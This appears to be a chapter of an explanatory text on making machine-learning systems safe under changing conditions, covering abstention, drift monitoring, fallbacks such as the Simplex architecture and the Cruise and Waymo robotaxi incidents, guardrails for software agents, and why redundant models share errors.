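Developers can also train models directly to abstain from answering. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains a model to give a fixed "I don't know" response, which software can easily recognise. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding shorter, more efficient reasoning also helps models abstain when a task is underspecified.

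Questions that left out necessary details remained difficult for models in a 2026 competition on answering questions from documents. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) reports that most models scored below 0.374 on these questions and tended to guess what the user meant, while large models scored 0.75 to 0.78 on answerable questions. The comparison includes small models and only 78 questions with missing details.

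A question can be unfamiliar to a model without being unanswerable. For example, a model may know too little about a rare disease to answer a question that a specialist would find easy. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on unanswerable questions about concepts that do not exist, and finds that a model's behaviour on these questions is a good guide to its behaviour on questions about rare real concepts.

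### Monitoring a system in use

Operators can also compare whole batches of data, such as this month's X-rays and last year's. A statistical test estimates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both batches came from the same distribution. The result depends heavily on the number of inputs. If patients' average age rises from 62 to 62.5, a test on 100,000 patients from each period will easily detect the change, although it may not matter, while a test on 200 from each period will almost certainly miss it. Testing many features also produces false alarms. With 50 independent features and a 1% false-alarm rate for each, about 40% of batch comparisons would report at least one change when nothing had changed.

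Lee ran three standard tests for changed inputs on the supply-chain data. All three indicated a shift on all eight tasks, including the sales office task, where coverage stayed at 99.9%. The size of the indicated shift had almost no relation to the loss, with correlations of at most 0.19. One test counted as positive partly because Lee used a cut-off of 0.002 instead of the conventional 0.1.

It is more useful to know how accurate the model is now, but measuring this requires labels, which often come late. A bank may learn only months after lending that a borrower has defaulted. The first labels to arrive are also a biased sample, because early defaults become known long before other loans are fully repaid. Several methods therefore estimate accuracy without new labels, but each relies on an assumption that cannot be confirmed from the new inputs.

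If the model is still well calibrated, its average confidence on the new inputs gives its accuracy. Importance weighting, described earlier as a training method, can also reweight old test results to match the new inputs, provided the right answer for each input has stayed the same. Optimal transport pairs each new input with a similar old example and uses that example's label. This assumes that the recorded inputs changed but the outcomes did not.

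Leest and colleagues use a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service to show how much these assumptions matter. They created two shifts that look alike in the data. In one, users listened less, which makes them more likely to leave. In the other, a fault recorded zero listening for half the users, whose real habits had not changed. The table gives the average error in estimates of the model's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of leavers the model identifies with the share of its warnings that are correct.

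| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Fault in the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption held, but when both changes happened together, an operator would have been better off reusing the old score than trusting either method.

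Their own method, counterfactual model testing, starts from an older batch with known labels. If the current logs show that a lookup of customer profiles fails for 30% of users, engineers blank out the same fields for 30% of the old users. They then reweight the old users to match the current population, using only fields that the fault did not affect, and score the model's predictions against the old labels. They estimate the gain from a repair by running the test again without the fault. For faults that left values missing in the music data, the average error in estimated accuracy was 3.0 points, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. The main experiments assumed that engineers had already identified each fault, which is often the hard part.

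A simulated 12-week run of the music model, with labels arriving 37 days late, shows why an alarm is a poor measure of harm. In week 6, the profile lookup failed for a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have helped little. A change in how payment types were coded did more damage. In week 12, restoring out-of-date listening records would have lowered F1.

The method did worst in week 8, when the model's performance fell sharply and the estimate did not show the drop. The share of users who left had nearly doubled since the week before, and Leest and colleagues could not establish why. Some harmful changes, such as the new threshold for high blood pressure, do not change the inputs, so no test of inputs can detect them.

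A regular sample of confirmed answers can reveal such changes, but it takes time. The fourth hospital sees about 67 pneumonia cases a month. If doctors confirmed the diagnosis in every case, including those the classifier did not flag, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would probably become clear within two months. A fall of three percentage points, the limit in the invented contract, would take six or seven months to exceed the margin of error.

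## What should a system do when it cannot do its task safely?

A system that cannot do its task safely should move to the lowest-risk state it can still reach, which is not always a standstill. Detecting a problem helps only if the system has a fallback: a simpler behaviour, another component or a person that takes over when the main system cannot continue. The EU's AI Act calls these backup or fail-safe plans.

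*Safety*, a textbook chapter on systems that use machine learning, advises developers to treat every machine-learned model as an unreliable component and to plan what the rest of the system will do when the model is wrong. It explains why with the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas above a set pressure can prevent the explosion even if the walls are thin. Improving a model's accuracy is like thickening the walls, because mistakes become rarer but each one does as much harm as before.

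### Stopping, carrying on or handing over

After a failure, a fail-safe system moves to a low-risk state, often by stopping. A fail-operational system keeps providing a reduced service because stopping would be dangerous. A system can also hand its task to a person. The right choice depends mainly on what happens if nobody does the task for a while.

| System | Usual fallback | Why it suits | When it fails |
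|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Stop | Signals hold back the trains behind | Fire in a tunnel |
| Aircraft | Keep flying with fewer functions, then land | It cannot stop in the air | No airport within reach |
| Diagnostic tool | Withhold the result and refer the case to a doctor | A doctor can do the task without the tool | No doctor is free |
| Software agent | Pause before any step it cannot undo, and ask | Waiting usually costs little | Half-finished work does harm |

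On many trains, air pressure in a pipe along the carriages keeps the brakes off, so a leak applies them even if nobody notices it. An aircraft needs working controls until it is on the ground, so after some faults an airliner's flight computers drop their automatic protections but still let the pilots steer. Designs that must keep working after a fault need spare components, while fail-safe designs like the train brakes often don't.

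An automated car may need both approaches. If its main computer fails on a motorway, the car has to keep steering for some seconds before it can stop somewhere safe.

### The minimal risk condition

SAE International, an engineering body, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot complete its trip. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term suggests more safety than the definition requires. The definition requires a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, but the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible, and SAE excludes safety from the document's scope.

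A self-driving car with a fault can brake in its lane, pull over or drive on to a depot. Braking in the lane requires almost no knowledge of the surroundings, but it may leave the car in the path of fast traffic. Stopping on the hard shoulder is usually safer, but to get there the car has to know where it is, detect the vehicles around it and steer between them. Reaching a safer position generally requires the car to do more, and it may have to rely on the abilities that have failed. A car with a flat tyre and working cameras should probably pull over, while one that has lost its cameras should probably brake in its lane.

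### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers can verify a simple controller far more thoroughly than a large neural network. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, uses a simple controller to limit the harm a complex one can do.

1. The complex controller runs the system in normal conditions.
2. Several times a second, a monitor checks whether the system is about to reach a point from which the simple controller could no longer keep it safe.
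3. If it is, a switch cuts off the complex controller's commands and passes on those of the simple controller.
4. The simple controller brings the system to a safe state and keeps it there until conditions allow a return.

Suppose a neural network drives a car, and the simple controller can only brake. The monitor switches to the brakes if

d − e ≤ vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)² / 2b

Here d is the measured distance to the nearest obstacle ahead, e is the largest possible error in that measurement, v is the car's speed, a is the greatest acceleration the network can command, and b is the deceleration the brakes can always deliver. The time τ is the longest that could pass before the brakes act if the monitor waited for its next check. The first two terms on the right are the distance the car could cover in that time at acceleration a. The last term is the braking distance from the speed the car would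 then have reached.

At 20 m/s, with τ = 0.5 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the car could travel 10.25 metres before the brakes act and another 44.1 metres while braking. If the distance measurement can be wrong by 2 metres, the monitor has to switch when the measured distance falls to about 56 metres.

The general rule replaces distance with a set of recoverable states, R, from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. The complex controller may stay in charge only if R contains every state the system could reach before the simple controller could next take effect. The car, for example, starts with enough room to stop. At each check, either it will still have enough room at the next one, whatever the network does, or it brakes now, while it still has room. The car therefore never hits the obstacle. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and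 the braking controller, but not the network.

The proof depends on several assumptions about the rest of the car:

- The sensors are never wrong by more than e. A sensor that misses an obstacle altogether breaks this assumption, and a monitor that gets its distances from the network it is supposed to check will share the network's blind spots.
- The brakes perform as assumed. If a wet road halves the deceleration to 2.5 m/s², the car could still hit the obstacle at about 15 metres per second, or 53 km/h.
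- The obstacle stays where it is. Designers can allow for moving obstacles by assuming a worst case, but if they assume that any pedestrian might run into the road at any moment, the car will barely be able to drive through a city.
- The monitor and the switch always run on time, so a fault in the network must not be able to slow them down or overrule them.
- Standing still is safe.

A larger margin e protects against worse measurements but makes the car brake unnecessarily more often. The monitor needs a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it, such as a clear distance of 80 metres. Otherwise, control could switch back and forth when the clear distance is around 56 metres.

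Aviation engineers call this approach runtime assurance. American F-16 fighters have carried a version of it since 2014, in which the pilot takes the place of the complex controller. A computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the computer rolls it upright, pulls it up and then returns control to the pilot. It waits until almost the last moment because fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would soon distrust a system that kept interrupting them.

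The method suits systems in which a sensor can measure how close the system is to a limit on a quantity such as distance, height or temperature. The pneumonia classifier has no such quantity to monitor, because its score for a missed case can look just like its score for a healthy patient.

### When the fallback does the damage

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to reach a minimal risk condition. According to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, the pedestrian had entered a crossing against the signal, and a Nissan with a human driver struck her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. Koopman used this report and its technical appendix to reconstruct the next few seconds.

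| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane; braking at once would have avoided her |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop, with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and find it already moving |
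| 5.8 | A slipping wheel triggers a gradual slowdown |
| 8.8 | The car comes to a final stop |

The engineering consultancy Exponent, which wrote the technical appendix, identified three errors that made the car drive on. As Carrier Management (2024) reports, the car's software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about the car's position. Exponent found no broken hardware or software. The car pulled over as its designers intended it to after a different kind of crash. Without the slipping wheel, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

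Pulling over after a minor side impact is a reasonable rule, since a stationary car can block traffic and cause further crashes. Cruise had already clashed with the city over cars that obstructed roads and emergency crews. The flaw was that the car chose its fallback using the same perception system that had just lost track of a person. Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from remote staff before moving again, because its recent data showed that it had probably struck a pedestrian and then lost track of her.

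A rough calculation supports this argument. Suppose dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute while somebody checks the cameras. The car should move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 10,000. After a collision close to a pedestrian whom the software can no longer find, the chance is far higher. One of the remote staff, who connected within five seconds, had seen the pedestrian land on the bonnet, so even a short wait might have prevented the dragging.

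### When a whole fleet stops

On 20 December 2025, a power cut that affected 130,000 customers at its peak knocked out traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo taxis that blocked traffic by stopping in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars sometimes also request confirmation from remote staff before crossing. One Saturday, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

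Such a backlog can grow quickly. In an invented example, 20 people each answer two requests a minute, so together they can handle 40 a minute, and on a normal day they receive 10. If a power cut raises demand to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait seven and a half minutes. Asking for help is sensible for a single car, but the fallback was sized for cars that need help at different times, and a power cut affects them all at once.

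Standing still can also make recovery harder. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. This is difficult if the system treats each car independently.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they would need less confirmation to cross dark signals. This reduces the load on staff but leaves more decisions to the software in unusual conditions. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should now require "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly". An earthquake could knock out signals, block roads and cut the cars' connection to remote staff at the same time.

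### Narrowing the operating domain

An operator can also respond to a weakness by keeping the system out of conditions that expose it. Waymo did this several times in 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, concerns cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. According to NHTSA, every affected car had these changes by 20 April.

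Freeway construction zones were harder to handle. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo recorded six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. It restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Their software had failed to recognise the zone, prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. From 16 June, it installed software that was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway rides on 25 June.

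Eight more incidents occurred in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to the documents for NHTSA recall 26E-086 reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

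California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The department pointed to three cars that had entered a construction closure near Burlingame. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) dates that event to 5 November, before the update, but *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (KQED), published on 17 November, places it in the previous week, so it is probably the same event as the one on 9 November.

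The department also cited a car that had tried to pass a police "traffic break", which Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes as a patrol car weaving slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back.

Waymo then suspended all freeway rides, and on 19 November it filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, but it had no permanent remedy yet, so it kept the cars off freeways. The other recall concerned junctions where police direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), this recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer. Waymo had completed the update for that fault on 6 November.

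Keeping the cars off freeways removed the hazard each time, but deciding when to return was harder. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four and a half days. At that rate, about half of all three-day periods would pass without an incident by chance. By the rule of three used earlier, Waymo would need about two weeks without an incident, with the same amount of driving, to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all, and about four and a half months to show that it had fallen to a tenth. The actual times needed are longer because several cars can enter the same closure, so the incidents are not independent. Waymo cannot collect this evidence from driverless rides while they are suspended, but Potter reports that it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

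A narrower domain also needs a boundary that the system can recognise. Avoiding only freeways with construction would have lost Waymo far less business than avoiding all freeways, but the cars could not reliably recognise construction, whereas a map shows which roads are freeways. For the same reason, a hospital can enforce a limit to fixed X-ray machines but not a limit to "images that the classifier reads well".

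Withdrawing a system can do harm if the alternative is worse. According to the company's figures given earlier, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so total injuries could rise if its freeway passengers switch to human-driven cars. But those figures cover every kind of road, and a low crash rate among motorists is weak evidence about the risk to a construction crew that believes its lane is closed.

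### The limits of human takeover

A person can take over only if someone is available, paying attention and has enough time. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 180 metres in six seconds. If a driver needs that long to look up, understand the scene and steer, the car has to recognise the problem at least that far away. In the Cruise crash, the staff connected quickly by human standards, but the car had started moving again after a twentieth of a second.

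People find it hard to keep paying attention to a system that rarely needs help. Someone who has watched a car drive correctly for 50 hours has little reason to expect a mistake in the next minute. Improving the system makes this problem worse, because failures become rarer and the supervisor gets less practice at handling them.

The handover also tends to come when the task is hardest, and the person may receive the same bad data that the system could not handle. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had unreliable speed readings and could not see the horizon in the dark. They let the aircraft stall, and all 228 people on board died.

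Designers can reduce these problems by making the system safe while it waits for a response. An X-ray that the software refers to a radiologist can wait a few minutes without harm, as long as the queue is short. A car can slow down and leave a larger gap before it signals its driver to take over, then stop if nobody responds.

### Fallbacks for software agents

A software agent, such as a language model that edits files, sends messages and places orders, usually has more time to react than a car. Its simplest fallback is to decline a task before starting. This does little harm if a person can do the task instead, but the agent must first recognise the problem, and models often failed to do so in the tests of unanswerable questions described earlier.

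Asking a person is better when the system needs only one missing fact to continue. If a question takes five minutes of someone's time and a mistake takes ten hours to repair, the system should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 1 in 120. But too many questions, like too many false alarms, make people careless, so the system should save its questions for decisions that matter and combine them when it can.

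Stopping halfway can be worse than finishing or never starting. An agent merging duplicate entries in a list of 50,000 customers might discover, after 20,000 entries, that two branches have used the same customer numbers for different people, so some of its merges are wrong. If it has been working on a copy, it can discard the copy and ask what to do. If it has been changing the live list, it can roll back only if it has kept a record of every change. Even then, staff may have added new orders to the merged entries, and somebody will have to work out which customer each order belongs to. The agent also cannot take back any emails it has sent to customers.

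An agent can do the reversible work first, check the result, and leave steps that are hard to undo, such as emails, payments and permanent deletions, until a person has approved them. A mistaken payment can be refunded, but by then the customer may have missed a bill.

*Safety* lists reversible actions, human oversight and guardrails among the standard ways to limit harm. Guardrails are controls outside the model that block unsafe actions. For example, a guardrail might block any command that deletes more than 100 records or spends more than $500. Like the braking monitor in the Simplex design, it works whether or not the agent has detected a problem. The agent could still delete 90 records at a time, so the limit has to apply to the running total. Exact rules are easy to write for money and records, but nobody can write an equally exact rule against sending a customer a misleading email.

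## When do redundant components make an AI system safer?

Redundant components make an AI system safer when they tend to fail on different inputs. Redundancy means having more than one component that can do the same job or check it, and the EU's AI Act names it as one way to achieve robustness. A backup that fails in the same situations as the main system adds little. The Cruise car's fallback, for example, relied on the perception software that had just lost track of a pedestrian.

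| Form | Example | Helps against | Little help against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate hardware | Two computers running the same model | A broken chip | The model's own mistakes |
| Different sensors | Camera and radar | Darkness, glare | Software that misreads the scene |
| Models that vote | Three separately trained classifiers | Accidents of training | A shortcut they all learned |
| A checker | A rule or second model that reviews each answer | Mistakes the checker can recognise | Mistakes the checker would also make |
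| A backup without machine learning | A simple braking controller | Errors peculiar to learned models | Bad data that reach both |

Identical channels guard against physical failures but not against a design fault that all of them contain (Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*). Two copies of a classifier normally give the same wrong answer to the same X-ray. Copies can still help if their inputs or internal states differ slightly. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records from one make of computer on which a second copy of the same software survived 82% of software failures, because the two copies were rarely in exactly the same state.

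### The arithmetic of common causes

Suppose a car has two pedestrian detectors, either of which can apply the brakes, and each misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss one pedestrian in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000).

A common-cause failure occurs when several components fail at once for the same reason. If two detectors each miss one case in 1,000, and a tenth of each detector's misses have a common cause, both will miss one case in 10,000 for that reason (0.1 × 1/1,000). Their other misses coincide in less than one case in a million, so they add little to this rate. The pair still misses only about a tenth as many cases as one detector, but about a hundred times as many as it would if the detectors failed independently. A third detector with the same weakness would barely reduce the rate.

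Distribution shift can make redundant models fail together, because an input that is strange to one model is often strange to others trained on similar data. Suppose two pedestrian detectors have not been trained on dense fog, and one pedestrian in 1,000 appears in it. Each detector misses 90% of pedestrians in fog and one in 10,000 elsewhere, so it misses about one in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses are independent both in fog and outside it, both detectors miss 81% of pedestrians in fog, or about eight in 10,000 of all pedestrians. The second detector therefore catches only about a fifth of the pedestrians the first one misses. If fog becomes ten times as common, so do the joint misses. If tested only on clear days, the pair would appear to miss just one pedestrian in 100 million.

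### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written by separate teams fail independently, as engineers had once hoped. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing it with each other. Each program had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

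Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases, but this happened in 1,255. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Students at different universities had made the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles.

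Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three programs deciding by majority vote were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why even programs written in complete isolation should fail together. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of an input x, meaning the share of all the programs that people might write for the task that would fail on x. For two programs picked at random and a random input X,

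P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X))

If the programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the square of the average difficulty. The actual probability is higher by the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. If one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the detector example, fog has a difficulty of 0.9 and other conditions 0.0001, and the variance accounts for nearly all the joint misses.

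Littlewood and colleagues describe an extension to versions built by two different methods, A and B. The covariance of θ_A and θ_B then replaces the variance. This covariance is small if the inputs that are hard for one method are not especially hard for the other. It can also be negative, and then the versions fail together less often than independent ones would.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agents made 69 attempts, using 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with an expected 115. Many made the same geometrical mistake, computing the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them. Majority voting among three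 programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program that caused more than half of all the failures.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming problems. Combining five AI-written programs by voting raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. The benefit depended much more on which models wrote the programs than on the programming language.

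### Models that make the same mistakes

Having several models vote can protect against a shift when the models differ by chance. Of the 16 network-control agents described earlier, five did badly in new conditions, so an operator who picked one at random would have a 31% chance of getting a bad one. The chance of a bad majority would be 21% with three agents and 14% with five. Averaging several networks also improved calibration under shift, as described earlier. But adding models doesn't help if the training data teach them all the same shortcut, because they will then make the same error.

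Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and they tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may arise because one wrong option is more plausible than the others, but shared errors make a vote among models less reliable whatever their cause.

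If n models have errors with an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula for the number of independent votes they are worth is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation (ρ) of 0.39 among nine language models used as judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the effective number of votes above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

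A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model taking part in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. Related models can also form a misleading majority. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about pictures, and found that on 1.5% to 6.5% of questions a majority of related models was wrong while the best model was right. Voting first within each family and then between families raised accuracy on those questions by 18 to 26 percentage points.

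Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all the models fail together, so they are an incomplete guide. An invented example with four equally common types of yes-or-no question shows why.

| Question type | Wrong in first group | Wrong in second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | A and B |
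| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both groups of three models, each model is wrong on half the questions and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, exactly the rate expected if their errors were independent. But all three are wrong together on a quarter of the questions in the first group and on none in the second. A majority vote is wrong on a quarter of the questions in the first group and on three quarters in the second. The second group would be better only if the system could tell which model to trust on each question, since at least one is always right.

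Chen tested 67 models, including the leading ones of mid-2026, on 330 mathematics questions. All 67 models failed on the same 17 questions (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as would be expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Errors in the answer key could account for some of these failures.

When one model checks another, the dangerous case is that both accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write its probability as

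p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between these errors. If each accepts 20% and ρ is 0.36, both accept 9.8%, against 4% if they were independent. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but halving the checker's error rate lowers it to 6.3%.

Gorbett and colleagues averaged those two correlations over pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families, using one method of reading the models' internal activity. Pairing different families lowered shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% with this method, but raised them from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A more accurate checker from the same developer may therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from a rival.

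### Finding diversity that survives a shift

Diversity among components is useful when they differ in whatever causes failures. For the fourth hospital, a second classifier trained on the same X-rays would probably have the same trouble with images from the portable machine. One trained on portable images from elsewhere would be more promising. A blood test for infection would differ even more, because its result does not depend on the X-ray machine. Separate teams can bring different ideas, but the missile programs showed that they can still make the same mistakes.

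You can test whether a redundant component makes an AI system safer by counting the cases in shifted data that both components get wrong. In an invented example, a hospital tries a second classifier alongside its first.

| Pneumonia cases | First misses | Second misses | Both miss | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test data, 1,200 | 120 | 120 | 24 | 12 |
| Portable machine, 400 | 116 | 100 | 70 | 29 |

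On the original data, the second classifier catches 80% of the cases that the first one misses, but on the portable images it catches only 40%. A developer who measured the overlap in their errors on the original data would therefore overestimate how much the backup helps with portable images, where the hospital needs it most.

Counting the errors two models share usually requires knowing the right answers, but Gorbett and colleagues can find some shared errors without them. If both models accept "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and also accept "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", they share an error, whichever statement is true. The check misses cases in which both models accept only the false statement.

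Testing cannot feasibly establish very low rates of joint failure. By the rule of three used earlier, a developer would need about three million cases without a joint failure to show that two channels fail together less than once in a million cases. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs.

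### What redundancy costs

Comparing two redundant components can reveal that one is wrong, but not which one. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that avoided this problem by treating any serious disagreement as a failure. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps and slats. The system disconnected if their outputs differed too much for too long, since the crew could land without it. A Swedish railway responded to such disagreement by turning its signals red. A system with no safe state to fall back on needs a rule for choosing between the answers.

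Every such rule trades missed dangers against false stops. Suppose each detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and triggers needless braking in one check in 1,000, and all errors are independent.

| Brake if | Missed pedestrians | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| The only detector says so | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either of two says so | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Both of two say so | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
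| Two of three say so | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |

Acting only when two out of three detectors agree appears to limit both missed detections and false alarms, but it requires a third detector and a voting component that can itself fail. Failures with a common cause would make both error rates worse.

Keeping teams apart can also restrict the communication between software and system engineers that helps to catch mistakes in the requirements. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written software for the 777 for this reason, while Airbus used it on several airliners.

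People may also become less careful because a backup exists. Suppose a radiologist misses 5% of pneumonia cases when working alone, but 20% once the classifier is installed, because they read less carefully. On familiar images the classifier misses 10% of cases, so if their errors are independent, both miss 2%, which is still better than the radiologist did alone. On portable images the classifier misses 29%, so both miss 5.8%, which is worse.

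### Sensors in driverless cars

Waymo's cars carry three kinds of sensor that fail in different ways. Cameras capture colours and signs, but need light and a clean lens. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and works in the dark. Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog far better than light does. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars on its sixth-generation system, with overlapping fields of view. The previous generation had 29 cameras and five lidars, and Electrek reports that the total number of sensors fell by 42%. Waymo kept all three kinds, but evidently judged that it could remove many individual sensors.

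Tesla relies on cameras alone. Elon Musk, its chief executive, called lidars "expensive sensors that are unnecessary" in 2019, according to Fortune (2025). According to *Waymo Deploys 29 Cameras, 5 Lidars for 'Superhuman' Safety*, Tesla's head of AI argues that cameras capture enough information and that the hard part is interpreting it. The camera-only approach has some merit because people drive mainly by sight, cheaper cars can be built in larger numbers, and a car with one kind of sensor never has to resolve conflicts between radar and camera readings.

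Waymo (2026) argues that more than 200 million miles of driving have shown that cameras alone are not enough for safe driverless service at scale. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice-president, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much". The company found that its system's perception was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with any one of them removed.

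That finding concerns Waymo's own system and does not show how well a rival could do with a system designed for cameras from the start. Waymo's low crash rate is evidence for its whole package of sensors, maps, software and remote staff, not for lidar alone. Thirumalai also told Fortune that nobody could compare Waymo's system statistically with another because there were no comparable safety measures. To settle the dispute, researchers would need crash and mileage data for both designs on similar roads in similar weather.

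Common-cause failures are still a weakness of camera-only cars. Extra cameras help if one breaks, but thick fog or darkness can affect all of them at once. The car therefore has to detect when visibility is too poor for its cameras, and slow down or stop in time. Some service is lost even when it does this reliably, and if it misjudges the visibility, it has no other kind of sensor to reveal the mistake.

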